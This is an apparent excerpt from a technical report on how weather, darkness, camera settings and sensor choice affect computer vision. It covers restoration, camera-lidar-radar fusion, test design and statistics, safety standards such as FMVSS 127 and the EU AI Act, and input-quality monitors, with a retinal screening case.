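Restoration software turns a blurred, noisy or foggy image into one that looks clean. Developers usually train it on pairs of clean and degraded images and judge the result by its similarity to the clean original. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

where the error is the difference in value at each pixel. Higher is better, but the measure gives every pixel equal weight. Suppose the software erases a distant pedestrian who covers 340 pixels of a one-megapixel image and differs from the background by 40. The mean squared error is 0.54 and the PSNR an excellent 51 decibels. Making the whole image brighter by 10 would hardly affect most detectors, but it lowers the PSNR to 28 decibels.

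How good an image looks to people is also an unreliable guide to how well a model can use it. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (2025) cites a study of more than 30,000 distorted images in which quality for human viewers differed substantially from quality for 30 models on seven tasks.

Restoration can also add false detail. If a face is too blurred to show the shape of the nose, the software fills in a shape that was common in its training images. The face then looks sharper but may resemble someone else. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Restore What Matters*, using videos of people filmed sometimes from kilometres away, through moving air that distorts the picture.

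When set to wrongly accept 0.1% of pairs showing different people, the recogniser matched 62.6% of pairs showing the same person. Restoring the videos first raised this to 63.5%. But in searches of a database, the share of people it missed rose from 51.2% to 51.6%. Guo and colleagues then added a filter that skips restoration for about 70% of the clips that are already clear, which reduced the missed share to 49.9%. Training the restoration and recognition software together raised correct matches to 64.1% but did not reduce the missed share further. Guo and colleagues report gains of over 3% on all measures in their introduction, but the average gain for the complete system in their results table is 1.0 point.

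Restoration helps more when a model was not trained on similarly degraded images. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) tested a detector trained only on clean aerial images. Artificial degradation reduced its average precision, and restoring the images recovered about 75% of the loss. Restoration also improved results on real degraded images. A detector trained on degraded images would probably gain less, because it would already have learned to handle some of the degradation.

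### SenseWeather

A robot with depth and infrared sensors can use them to restore a colour image with information that the colour camera missed. Existing models can then process the restored image without retraining. *SenseWeather* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a simulator with an island base, three docks and an oil refinery. It adapted two image generators, Qwen-Image-Edit and RealFill, using about 10,000 sets of images from one dock. The test set has 625 images in severe rain, snow, dust, fog or darkness, mostly from the other four places.

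They compared restoration from colour alone with restoration from colour, depth and infrared. Adding depth and infrared improved the results of all five detectors with both generators, by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points. It also improved the results in all 12 comparisons where vision-language models counted or identified objects, by 1.3 to 7.1 points. The table shows average precision for four of the detectors, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%. It omits the fifth, which scored only 4.0% even on clear images.

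| Image given to the detector | Grounding DINO | Florence-2 | OmDet-Turbo | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded, no restoration | 30.9% | 15.0% | 9.8% | 5.7% |
| RealFill, colour only | 26.3% | 9.3% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| RealFill, with depth and infrared | 30.5% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen, colour only | 35.7% | 18.3% | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Qwen, with depth and infrared | 41.1% | 20.8% | 13.1% | 7.3% |
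| Clear image | 42.1% | 24.2% | 14.1% | 7.5% |

The choice of generator mattered more than the extra sensors. Even with depth and infrared, three of these four detectors scored lower on RealFill's images than on the unrestored ones. Developers should therefore compare every restoration method with no restoration. PSNR can't replace this test, because adding the extra sensors lowered the PSNR of Qwen's images but improved every detector's score.

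Averaged over both generators, the extra sensors added 7.1 points in fog, 6.4 in dust and 4.3 in darkness, but only 0.9 in rain and nothing in snow. Ke and colleagues note that simulated rain and snow changed the images much less than fog and dust did. Fog weakens the signals of real depth sensors, so the gain may be smaller in real fog.

Weather intensity was a poor guide to how hard a task was. In a separate test with ten fixed viewpoints, Ke and colleagues increased the intensity in ten steps. The images changed more at almost every step, but the detectors' scores were only weakly related to intensity and sometimes rose as it increased. Thicker fog may make little difference if the target is close, or if the detector already misses it in thin fog. Each combination of weather and intensity has only ten images, so chance may explain some of the irregularity. Even so, a system that passes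 in heavy simulated fog may fail in light fog.

### Cameras, thermal cameras, lidar and radar

Depth and infrared sensors can also feed a detector directly. The main sensors for vehicles measure different things and fail under different conditions.

| Sensor | What it measures | Darkness | Fog | Rain and snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Reflected visible light, which shows colour, texture and outlines | Needs lamps | Loses contrast with distance | Streaks, flakes and drops hide parts of the view |
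| Thermal camera | Infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature | Needs no light | Loses range, more so in fog with large droplets | Wet surfaces cool and lose contrast |
| Lidar | Distance, from the travel time of laser pulses | Supplies its own light | Loses range and records false points from droplets | Flakes and drops cause false points, and ice can cover the sensor |
| Radar | Distance and speed, from reflected radio waves | Supplies its own signal | Hardly affected | Slightly weakened by heavy rain |

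Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. At a visibility of 100 metres, about 22% of the light gets through 50 metres of fog, so the sensor receives only about 5% of the light that an object 50 metres away would return in clear air. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss.

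The long waves also give radar a coarse picture. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or 2 metres at 50 metres, so radar may not separate a pedestrian from a parked car next to them. *All Weather Perception* (2016) found in road trials that weather affected radar less than the other sensors, but that radar often failed to detect pedestrians. The camera performed worst in darkness and glare but better than lidar in rain and snow.

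*RADE-Net* (2026) compares detectors on K-Radar, a set of Korean driving recordings in different weather. The table shows each detector's average precision at locating cars in three dimensions.

| Sensors | Detector | Normal weather | Fog | Rain | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Voxel-RCNN | 81.8% | 48.8% | 47.1% | 37.2% |
| Radar | RTNH | 49.9% | 52.8% | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Camera and lidar | MixedFusion | 84.5% | 53.3% | 55.3% | 44.9% |
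| Camera and radar | DPFT | 55.7% | 63.1% | 49.0% | 50.5% |

Lidar scores far higher than radar in normal weather but lower in fog and heavy snow. Radar scores higher in fog than in normal weather, probably because the recordings differ in other ways, such as the traffic.

Lidar performs worse in snow partly because snow and ice cover the sensor. *K-Radar* (2022) reports that sleet froze on the lidar's front surface and that heavy snow piled up there within five minutes of driving. In the recordings for *RADIATE* (2020), a British dataset, heavy snow could block the sensors within three minutes. Flakes in the air also interfere with lidar, but *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) cites a study that found little effect from flakes more than 10 metres away. A heated cover could keep the lidar clear and so recover part of the lost performance without another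 type of sensor.

### Early and late fusion

Combining sensors is called fusion. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges their lists of objects. Suppose a camera detector misses 30% of pedestrians at night and a thermal detector misses 20%. If their misses are independent and the car brakes when either one reports a person, it misses only 6%, but it also brakes for false alarms from either one. If the car requires both to agree, it has fewer false alarms but misses 44%.

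In early fusion, the software combines the sensors' measurements before it detects objects. A faint outline in the camera image and three lidar points may be enough for a detector that uses both, even if neither would be enough alone. But the measurements have to line up, and a small error in the camera's angle can match lidar points to the wrong pixels. Many recent systems combine the data at an intermediate stage, after a network has extracted features from each sensor's measurements.

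Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, measured the benefit of this kind of fusion on K-Radar. Adding lidar to CRN, a camera and radar detector, raised its average precision for cars on an overhead map from 41.5% to 66.4% over all weather. The score rose from 66.3% to 87.1% in fog and from 40.4% to 49.1% in heavy snow.

Adding a sensor can also make the results worse. Park and colleagues added a camera to two detectors that use lidar and radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF, and sorted the recordings by how much rain, snow or fog obscured the camera's view.

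| Detector | Version | Clear view | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | Lidar and radar only | 77.0% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| L4DR | Camera added | 81.5% | 77.5% | 55.6% |
| L4DR | Camera added, weighted by reliability | 80.4% | 82.1% | 59.0% |
| 3D-LRF | Lidar and radar only | 68.8% | 73.0% | 38.8% |
| 3D-LRF | Camera added | 69.8% | 68.8% | 25.4% |
| 3D-LRF | Camera added, weighted by reliability | 72.2% | 74.5% | 38.4% |

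With the view fully blocked, a plain camera addition cost 3D-LRF more than 13 points, although its lidar and radar data were unchanged. The weighted version avoids almost all of this loss. During training, it learns from examples of clear and blocked views how well the camera's features should match those from lidar and radar at the same place. A small network then estimates the reliability R of each part of the image, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the camera's features there by

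0.2 + 0.8 × R

so that a fully unreliable part keeps a fifth of its strength. When the network had to learn the weights from detection errors alone, without examples of blocked views, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6% to 76.4%.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla's driver-assistance software relies on cameras and stopped using radar in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. He said that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, and that cameras with neural networks make sense because people drive with eyes and brains.

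The first argument is that signals can conflict. If radar indicates an obstacle where the camera shows an empty road, the software has to choose between them. A metal bridge over the road can cause such a false echo, and braking for it may cause a crash. The 3D-LRF results support the general point that a poor signal can spoil a good one, although the poor signal there came from the camera. They also show that weighting signals by reliability can prevent most of the harm, so the argument is stronger against simple fusion than against additional sensors.

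Human drivers show that visible light is enough for much of driving, but they also crash in fog and darkness. A car with radar could do better than a person in those conditions.

Another argument for using cameras alone is that each additional sensor costs money, must be calibrated and needs computing power. In the *RAF* experiment, adding a camera to L4DR roughly doubled its computation, from 140 to 287 billion operations per frame, and reduced its speed from 5.4 to 4.2 frames a second. A cheaper set of sensors can also go on more cars, which then record more rare situations for training. About 3.2 million Teslas in the US have the software. If each recorded one clip a day under the mix of conditions assumed in the earlier 60-cell table, about 1,600 clips a day would show fog on an unlit road. But training on more clips can't help a model detect objects that fog hides from its cameras.

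The argument for combining different types of sensors is that they fail under different conditions. Radar's score on K-Radar changed little in fog and heavy snow, and adding lidar to a camera and radar helped in every type of weather. Jalopnik argues that radar might have prevented some of the Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust that US regulators are investigating. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the crashes alone what radar would have detected. The article also claims that such conditions have little effect on lidar, but the K-Radar results for fog contradict this.

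Redundant sensors help less when one cause disables several of them, as heavy snow can. Their benefit also depends on the object being detected. K-Radar's scores here cover only cars, which reflect radar strongly, so they don't measure how much radar would help a camera detect a pedestrian on an unlit road. Thermal cameras may be more useful for that, since a person is usually warmer than the road at night.

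## Testing a system for the conditions of its use

Where and when a vehicle drives determines whether it needs a thermal camera or only a better exposure setting. A test should therefore start from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work.

The maker of a delivery van that brakes automatically for pedestrians cannot test it in all weather, so the maker might specify paved roads, speeds up to 50 kilometres an hour, day and night, visibility of at least 100 metres and at most 10 millimetres of rain an hour. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives developers of automated vehicles a common vocabulary for specifying such conditions. It sorts them into scenery (such as the type of road), environment (such as weather and light) and moving objects. These categories describe the van's surroundings, so the maker should also specify the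 camera model, its position and the version of its image-processing software.

The maker then divides each condition into levels and combines the levels into test cells, as in the earlier table of 60 cells for training images. Some cells should lie at the limits of the domain, such as a visibility of exactly 100 metres. Milder levels need tests too, because performance doesn't always fall steadily with severity, as the glass blur results in *VLM-RobustBench* showed.

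Before the test, the maker also has to decide what counts as a trial and what counts as a pass. For the van, a trial could be one approach to a pedestrian, and the system passes if it detects the person early enough for the van to stop.

### Averages and sample size

Suppose 90% of a test's images show daytime and 10% show night, and a system is right on 95% of the daytime images and 60% of the night images. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%, and the night images account for 47% of its errors. An update that raises daytime accuracy to 97% but lowers night accuracy to 50% would raise the average to 92.3%, so a developer who looked only at the average would install it. Reporting day and night accuracy separately would show the drop at night. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends this practice, which is called disaggregated evaluation.

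Each cell then needs enough trials of its own. If the system misses a share p of pedestrians and the trials are independent, the probability of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 30 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. Bounding the miss rate at 1% requires about 300 trials without a miss under the same conditions.

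One miss in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 1.6%, and the developer would need about 470 trials in total, with no further miss, to bring it down to 1%. Good systems can also fail such a test by chance. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5% gets through 300 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. A longer test separates good systems from worse ones more reliably. If the developer runs 2,000 trials and allows up to 12 misses, the same system passes about 79% of the time, while one with a miss rate of 1% passes only 4% of the time.

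Testing many cells increases the risk of a false pass. If the miss rate were exactly 1% in all 60 cells, about three cells would still have no misses in 300 trials. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, the developer would need about 700 trials without a miss in each cell.

### Frames from the same video

Three hundred frames from one video are not 300 independent trials. At 30 frames a second, they show ten seconds of the same person in the same coat under the same lamp, and a detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. Statisticians correct for this with

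effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number per video and ρ is the correlation between results from the same video. With ρ = 0.9, the 300 frames are worth 1.1 independent trials. Thirty such videos contain 9,000 frames but are worth only about 33 trials, so even a perfect result would leave an upper bound of about 9%.

Runs on a test track can depend on one another if they all use the same dummy, clothes and stretch of road. Three hundred such runs show how reliably the system detects that dummy, but not how it handles people who look different. Developers should therefore vary the people, places, days and individual cameras within each combination of test conditions.

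### Setting priorities

With 300 trials in each cell, the 60-cell table would require 18,000 trials. The roughly 80 million camera disturbances possible in Shahbeigi and colleagues' example are too many to test. Developers can rank cells by expected harm, which is the share of driving multiplied by the likely miss rate and the severity of a miss. In the table, dry daylight accounts for 56% of driving and dry unlit roads at night for 4%. If the system misses 0.1% of pedestrians in dry daylight and 5% on dry unlit roads at night, it will miss more than three times as many pedestrians on the unlit roads, assuming that pedestrians are equally common in both conditions. The initial miss rates will be rough guesses from simulation or an older system, so developers should update the ranking as results come in.

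Developers can also run fewer trials by testing every pair of conditions instead of every combination. With four light levels, five types of weather and three cameras, a well-chosen set of 20 combinations includes every pair, such as fog with camera C. This reduces the number of trials to 6,000, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular conditions coincide.

The maker can also narrow the operational design domain. A van that isn't allowed to drive in fog on unlit roads doesn't have to detect pedestrians there, as long as it can recognise those conditions and stop.

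### Combined conditions

Two conditions interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians on a dry day, 4% on a rainy day, 10% on a dry night and 25% on a rainy night. Rain alone adds 2 percentage points and darkness alone adds 8, so without an interaction the detector would miss 12% on a rainy night. The other 13 points come from the interaction. Calculating the interaction requires results from all four combinations, including a dry night, which the Virginia rain tests lacked.

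Camera settings are harder to separate because they depend on the light and on one another. Automatic exposure raises the ISO in the dark, so most high-ISO images are also dark. Suppose a model has the following accuracy on 1,000 test images.

| Light | High ISO | Low ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 60% of 400 images | 65% of 100 images |
| Bright | 90% of 100 images | 95% of 400 images |

Overall, the model is right on 66% of the high-ISO images and 89% of the low-ISO ones. This 23-point difference overstates the effect of high ISO, which lowers accuracy by only 5 points at either light level.

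Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026, propose a method for separating such effects. The developer first draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, for example from lighting to exposure time. The graph determines which other factors the analysis has to adjust for. A second model, built from many decision trees, then learns to predict from the recorded settings whether the vision model will be right. The effect of a factor V is

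effect of V = average over all images of [ μ(w, new value of V) − μ(w, old value of V) ]

where w stands for the image's other relevant settings and μ is the predicted probability of a correct answer. In the ISO example, an ideal version of this calculation gives −5 points.

To check the method, Drenkow and colleagues generated ten random graphs, each linking five corruptions such as blur, noise and low contrast. They applied these mixtures of corruptions to ImageNet pictures and tested three classifiers on them. Because they controlled the corruptions, they could also measure each one's true effect directly by setting it to a fixed level in every picture. The method's estimates were wrong by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points on average. This error is small compared with the average loss of 5 points, but it could reverse the order of two corruptions with similar effects. Leaving up to four arrows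 out of the graph increased the average error by less than half a point.

The effect of a corruption depended strongly on which other corruptions were in the picture. Impulse noise alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.1 points, but in two of the mixtures it lowered accuracy by only 7.0 and 12.4 points. One reason may be that the other corruptions had already caused errors on many of the same pictures. A benchmark that applies one corruption at a time can therefore mislead developers about which corruptions to address first when a camera's images have several at once.

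Drenkow and colleagues use the interaction of aperture, ISO and exposure time as their motivating example, but their test left out ISO. They rendered scenes of simple objects while varying the lighting, exposure, aperture and number of rendering cycles, which affects how grainy the picture is. They tested six programs that divide a picture into separate objects, and lighting had the largest effect on all six. Two of the programs, GNM and SPAIR, had nearly equal average scores of 57.8% and 57.5%, but the change in lighting shifted GNM's score by 12.7 points and SPAIR's by only 3.1. The ranking of the factors depends on how much the test varies each one, so lighting may not have the largest effect in other uses.

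All the images were simulated, because public benchmarks rarely record the camera settings. A developer who records new test images can save the settings with each one. The method also needs a record of the other important causes. If rain affects both the exposure and the accuracy but nobody recorded it, the analysis may attribute the rain's effect to the exposure.

### Weather and a partly hidden stop sign

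Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested combinations of weather and obstructions in the driving simulator CARLA for the US standards institute NIST. A simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles an hour (48 kilometres an hour). Five detectors each give the probability that they see the sign, with values below 0.20 counted as zero. The average has to reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance:

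stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in kilometres an hour, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.75, typical of dry asphalt, the distance is about 26 metres.

Vassilev and colleagues first combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). Of the weather settings, fog and a low sun, including darkness, had the largest effect. They then ran 1,056 more scenarios with finer steps, more severe weather and more kinds of obstruction. A developer with too many combinations of conditions to test fully could also use a coarse search to decide where to test in detail.

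In clear weather, an ambulance that partly hid the sign delayed detection until the car was 13.55 metres away. With the same ambulance, the average reached 0.75 at about 12.55 metres on a rainy night, and at 11 to 12 metres both in daytime rain and in a mixture of cloud, rain, fog and darkness. The car travels 13.4 metres in its one-second reaction time, so it would have had almost no room to brake even in clear weather. The ambulance caused most of the delay and the weather added at most about 2.5 metres, so these cases are weak evidence about the effect of combined weather. Rain at night also made detection less stable, as the average rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and then fell to 0.55 before recovering.

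A more severe example combined heavy rain, fog and a low sun with a tree in front of the sign. The average rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres, then fell, and became reliable only at about 8 metres. A test that stopped at the first successful detection would have missed the later failure.

The pass mark is too lenient for wet roads. Vassilev and colleagues calculate a stopping distance of 50.7 metres on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, but they use the dry-road distance of 25.55 metres as the pass mark in every scenario. A detector could pass in simulated rain and still recognise the sign about 25 metres too late. The five detectors were also trained on general images and didn't come from a car maker, so their recognition distances don't apply to cars on sale.

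### Field, track, laboratory and simulation

| Type of test | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Real scenes, people and weather | Rare cells take very long to fill, and conditions change together |
| Test track | Real cameras and vehicles under repeatable conditions | Few backgrounds and dummies, and artificial weather |
| Laboratory | Precise control of light and instrument settings | Simple scenes, often without motion |
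| Simulation | Thousands of combinations, including dangerous ones | Errors in the simulated light, weather or camera |

In the 60-cell table, fog on an unlit road with camera C makes up 0.005% of driving. A developer would need about six million drives to get 300 in these conditions by chance. Simulation can produce these conditions immediately, but the results are useful only if the simulated fog affects the detector as real fog does.

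A developer can check a simulator by repeating some track runs in it with the same speed, visibility and dummy. If the vehicle detects the dummy at 40 metres on the track but at 60 metres in simulation, the simulator makes detection too easy. A simulator may match the track in one kind of weather but not in another, so fog and rain need separate checks. The developer can then use the simulator to find difficult combinations of conditions, and test those on the track or in targeted drives.

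Hospitals can also scan the same slides on two scanners to help find the cause of a drop in performance. A trial run, like the one by Kelly and colleagues in London, shows how the system works with the local patients and staff.

### Laws, guidance and standards

Some official tests specify the light and weather. Most laws and standards instead describe what the developer has to achieve or document.

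| Rule or standard | What it specifies | What it leaves to the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Representative data and appropriate accuracy and robustness | Test conditions and accuracy limits | Law, with delayed dates for high-risk systems |
| US FDA guidance on AI devices | Results for relevant subgroups, including data acquisition equipment | Choice of machines and number of cases | Recommendations, published as a draft in January 2025 |
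| US standard FMVSS 127 | Light, speeds, dummies, weather and road surface | All conditions outside the official test | Law, with a deadline of 2029 and a proposal to delay it |
| Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols | Scenarios by day and at night | Conditions outside the protocols | Consumer rating |
| ISO 34503 | Vocabulary for describing operating conditions | Which conditions the system should handle | Standard from 2023 |
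| ISO 21448 | Process for finding conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour | The conditions themselves and the acceptable risk | Standard from 2022 |

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and requires developers to consider the particular setting in which the system will be used. That setting can include a hospital's scanner or the lighting at a border gate, though the article mentions neither. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but sets no minimum for darkness, fog or a new camera. Developers must also declare their accuracy figures in the system's instructions.

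An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that includes biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that developers who follow those standards will be presumed to comply with the law. The standards could therefore settle much of what the Act leaves open. In TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), the lawyer Andreas Splittgerber says that the Act defines outcomes broadly, while the standards should set out how to comply. Cars have their own EU approval rules, so Articles 10 and 15 don't apply to them directly.

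FMVSS 127 is much more specific, requiring new light vehicles to brake automatically for other vehicles and for pedestrians, including pedestrians in the dark. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* defines darkness as at most 0.2 lux, excluding light from the car's own lamps, and requires separate tests with dipped and full-beam headlamps. Daylight tests need at least 2,000 lux. No official test covers the light levels between these limits, a gap of about 13 stops that includes much of twilight and ordinary street lighting.

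They also exclude rain, snow, fog, wet roads, dirty sensors and driving towards a low sun. Tests of braking behind another vehicle take place only in daylight. A car that passes could still miss a pedestrian on a wet street under lamps, the setting in which the detectors in the Virginia tests had trouble with the dummy. However, the exact conditions let testers repeat the test and compare cars.

Earlier night tests were often easier than those in FMVSS 127. Driving Vision News contrasts the standard with tests that seem to match the older protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers. Most of those night tests had street lighting, and the only one without it used full headlamps at up to 60 kilometres an hour. FMVSS 127 requires pedestrian braking to work at up to 73 kilometres an hour. Euro NCAP changed its protocols in 2026 and now also checks whether systems cope with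 variations on the standard scenarios, which makes it harder for a car maker to tune a system to a single dummy and speed.

The American rule on automatic emergency braking may apply later than planned. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) traces it to a 2021 law, and the final rule followed in May 2024. A car industry association challenged the rule in January 2025, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court put the case on hold the following month. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days, and the 2029 deadline remains in force until the agency adopts a new one, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency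 Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the extension as settled.

NHTSA justifies the delay by citing preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had difficulty avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency fears that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles in time and therefore unable to sell them. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The test results support the claim that some current cars would fail, but they don't show that manufacturers need until 2031 to improve them.

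ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as glare that keeps a working camera system from detecting a pedestrian. Developers look for conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk and then search for conditions they had overlooked. This search can uncover problems that no official test includes, but its success depends on how thorough the developer is, so it works best when combined with fixed tests.

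### Retesting after a change

The jump in recalls after the software upgrade in Scottish breast screening shows why developers should retest a system after an update to the camera's or scanner's software, just as they should after an update to the model.

Which test data a developer can reuse depends on what changed. After a model update, the old test images are still suitable. After an update to the image signal processor, the developer can run stored raw sensor readings through the new software, as long as the update does not change exposure control. A new lens or sensor requires new recordings, ideally made with the old and new cameras side by side. Raw readings take more space than finished images, but storing them can save months of driving after an update.

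Testing the old and new versions of a system on the same scenes makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version misses 50 of 1,000 independent pedestrians. The new version finds 5 of these but misses 20 that the old version found, for a total of 65. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 25 changed results would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of at least 20 losses would be only 0.2%. If each version were tested on a different 1,000 pedestrians, the difference between miss rates of 5.0% and 6.5% could easily be due to chance. The developer should make this comparison for every important combination of conditions, because an update that improves daytime images may blur those taken at night.

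The US and EU have different rules for changes to AI systems. The FDA lets makers of AI devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests each one must pass. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A plan could cover support for another manufacturer's scanner. Under the EU AI Act, Legal 500 reports, high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An update to a hospital's scanner might not count as a change to the AI system's design, even if it alters the system's results.

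Owners can also change a car's camera view, for example by raising the suspension. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists a workshop on 10 December 2026 about how such modifications affect driver-assistance systems.

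## Detecting unusable input during operation

A delivery van whose operational design domain excludes dense fog has to detect dense fog when it encounters it. This requires a runtime monitor, a program that checks the input or the model's output while the system is running. When a monitor finds a problem, it triggers a response, such as warning the driver, requesting a new photograph or stopping the vehicle.

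### Monitors for poor input

The simplest monitors calculate an image-quality score from the pixels. To measure sharpness, for example, software can add the values of each pixel's left and right neighbours and subtract twice the pixel's own value. In a row where the value jumps from 50 to 150, this gives 100 and −100 at the two pixels beside the edge. If blur spreads the jump over five equal steps, it gives 20 at one end of the slope, −20 at the other and 0 in between. The score is the sum of the squared results, so the blur lowers it from 20,000 to 800.

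Such a score also depends on the scene and the noise. A plain white wall scores close to zero even in perfect focus. Random noise with a typical size of 10 adds about 600 per pixel, or 60,000 over a row of 100 pixels, so a grainy night image can be mistaken for a sharp one.

Lens-blockage detectors can use a vehicle's motion. As a car drives, the street moves through the picture, but mud on the lens stays in the same place. Software can flag any patch whose pixels hardly change for several seconds, apart from known ones such as the car's bonnet. This doesn't work while the car is standing still. Fog leaves no fixed patch to detect, and water drops are harder to find than mud because the light passing through them changes with the scene.

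Detectors of unfamiliar input compare the features that a network computes for a new image with those of its training images. If a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, a value of 9 is four standard deviations away, and the detector flags the image. But such a detector can flag a usable image, such as a clear photograph of a new type of lorry, and miss an unusable one that looks familiar, such as a photograph of a street too dark to show a pedestrian. In the ImageNet-ES experiment, one detector of this kind rated many photographs as familiar although the classifier had mislabelled them.

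A vehicle with several types of sensor can also compare their outputs. If the camera keeps missing objects that both radar and lidar report, the camera is probably at fault, but a single conflict between camera and radar doesn't show which one is wrong. A car with only cameras can compare those whose views overlap, which reveals mud on one lens but not fog that affects all of them.

### Confidence on a bad image

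A monitor can also use the model's own confidence, but this is often high when the image is bad. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(class) = e^z / (sum of e^z over all classes)

The probabilities always add up to 100%, and there is no class for "too dark to tell" unless the developer adds one. Suppose a clear image gives "empty road" a score of 6 and "pedestrian" a score of 2. The probability of an empty road is 98%. In a nearly black image, the scores depend mostly on constants that the network learned in training. If dark patches in the training images usually showed empty road, the scores might be 4 and 1, and the probability would still be 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so it doesn't show that both have dropped.

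Object detectors attach confidence scores only to the boxes they report. If a detector reports no boxes in a black image, its output is the same as for an empty road, with no low score for a monitor to detect. Developers could instead train a model to mark unreadable areas, using masks like those that annotators made for ACDC.

### Quality gates

A quality gate is a monitor that rejects any input scoring below a threshold. Suppose a diagnostic model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong. If the gate rejects 200 images and the model gets 4% of the other 800 wrong, 32 errors remain. The gate has removed 68 errors but also 132 correct answers, and the 200 rejected cases must be handled another way, such as with a new photograph or an examination by a specialist. Rejecting 200 images at random would have left about 80 errors, so this gate is good at picking out difficult images.

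As a gate becomes stricter, each additional rejection usually removes fewer errors. For example, if a system makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, rejecting the first 200 images might remove 68 errors, while rejecting another 200 might remove only 20. That would leave 12 errors in the remaining 600 images, an error rate of 2%.

If specialists misjudge 5% of the 200 rejected cases, that adds 10 errors, for a total of 42. Some patients may also never reach the specialist. If 20 of the 200 have the disease and 30% of those 20 miss the second appointment, six people go undiagnosed. The 4% error rate excludes these errors and missed diagnoses, so developers who report accuracy on accepted images should also report how many images the gate rejected and what happened to those cases.

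### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and screening can find it before a patient loses sight. In Thai clinics, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists. For images that looked normal to the nurse, results typically took one to two weeks. Google developed a system to give results immediately. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found that the model required better images than clinics with few resources could reliably achieve.

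Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's report on the study by Beede and colleagues. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. If the system rejected an image, the patient was told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. The rejections frustrated nurses most when they believed the eye was healthy.

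Nurses also lost time retaking or editing rejected images. Editing is risky because brightening a dark photograph may get it past a quality check without restoring detail. Slow internet connections added to the delays because the system processed the images on remote computers. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours of a day.

The share of patients affected can be higher than the share of images rejected, because each patient has both eyes photographed. If a gate rejects 20% of images and one rejection is enough for a referral, 36% of patients would need another visit, assuming rejections are independent. A patient's two photographs come from the same room and camera, so they are more likely to be rejected together, and the share would probably lie between 20% and 36%.

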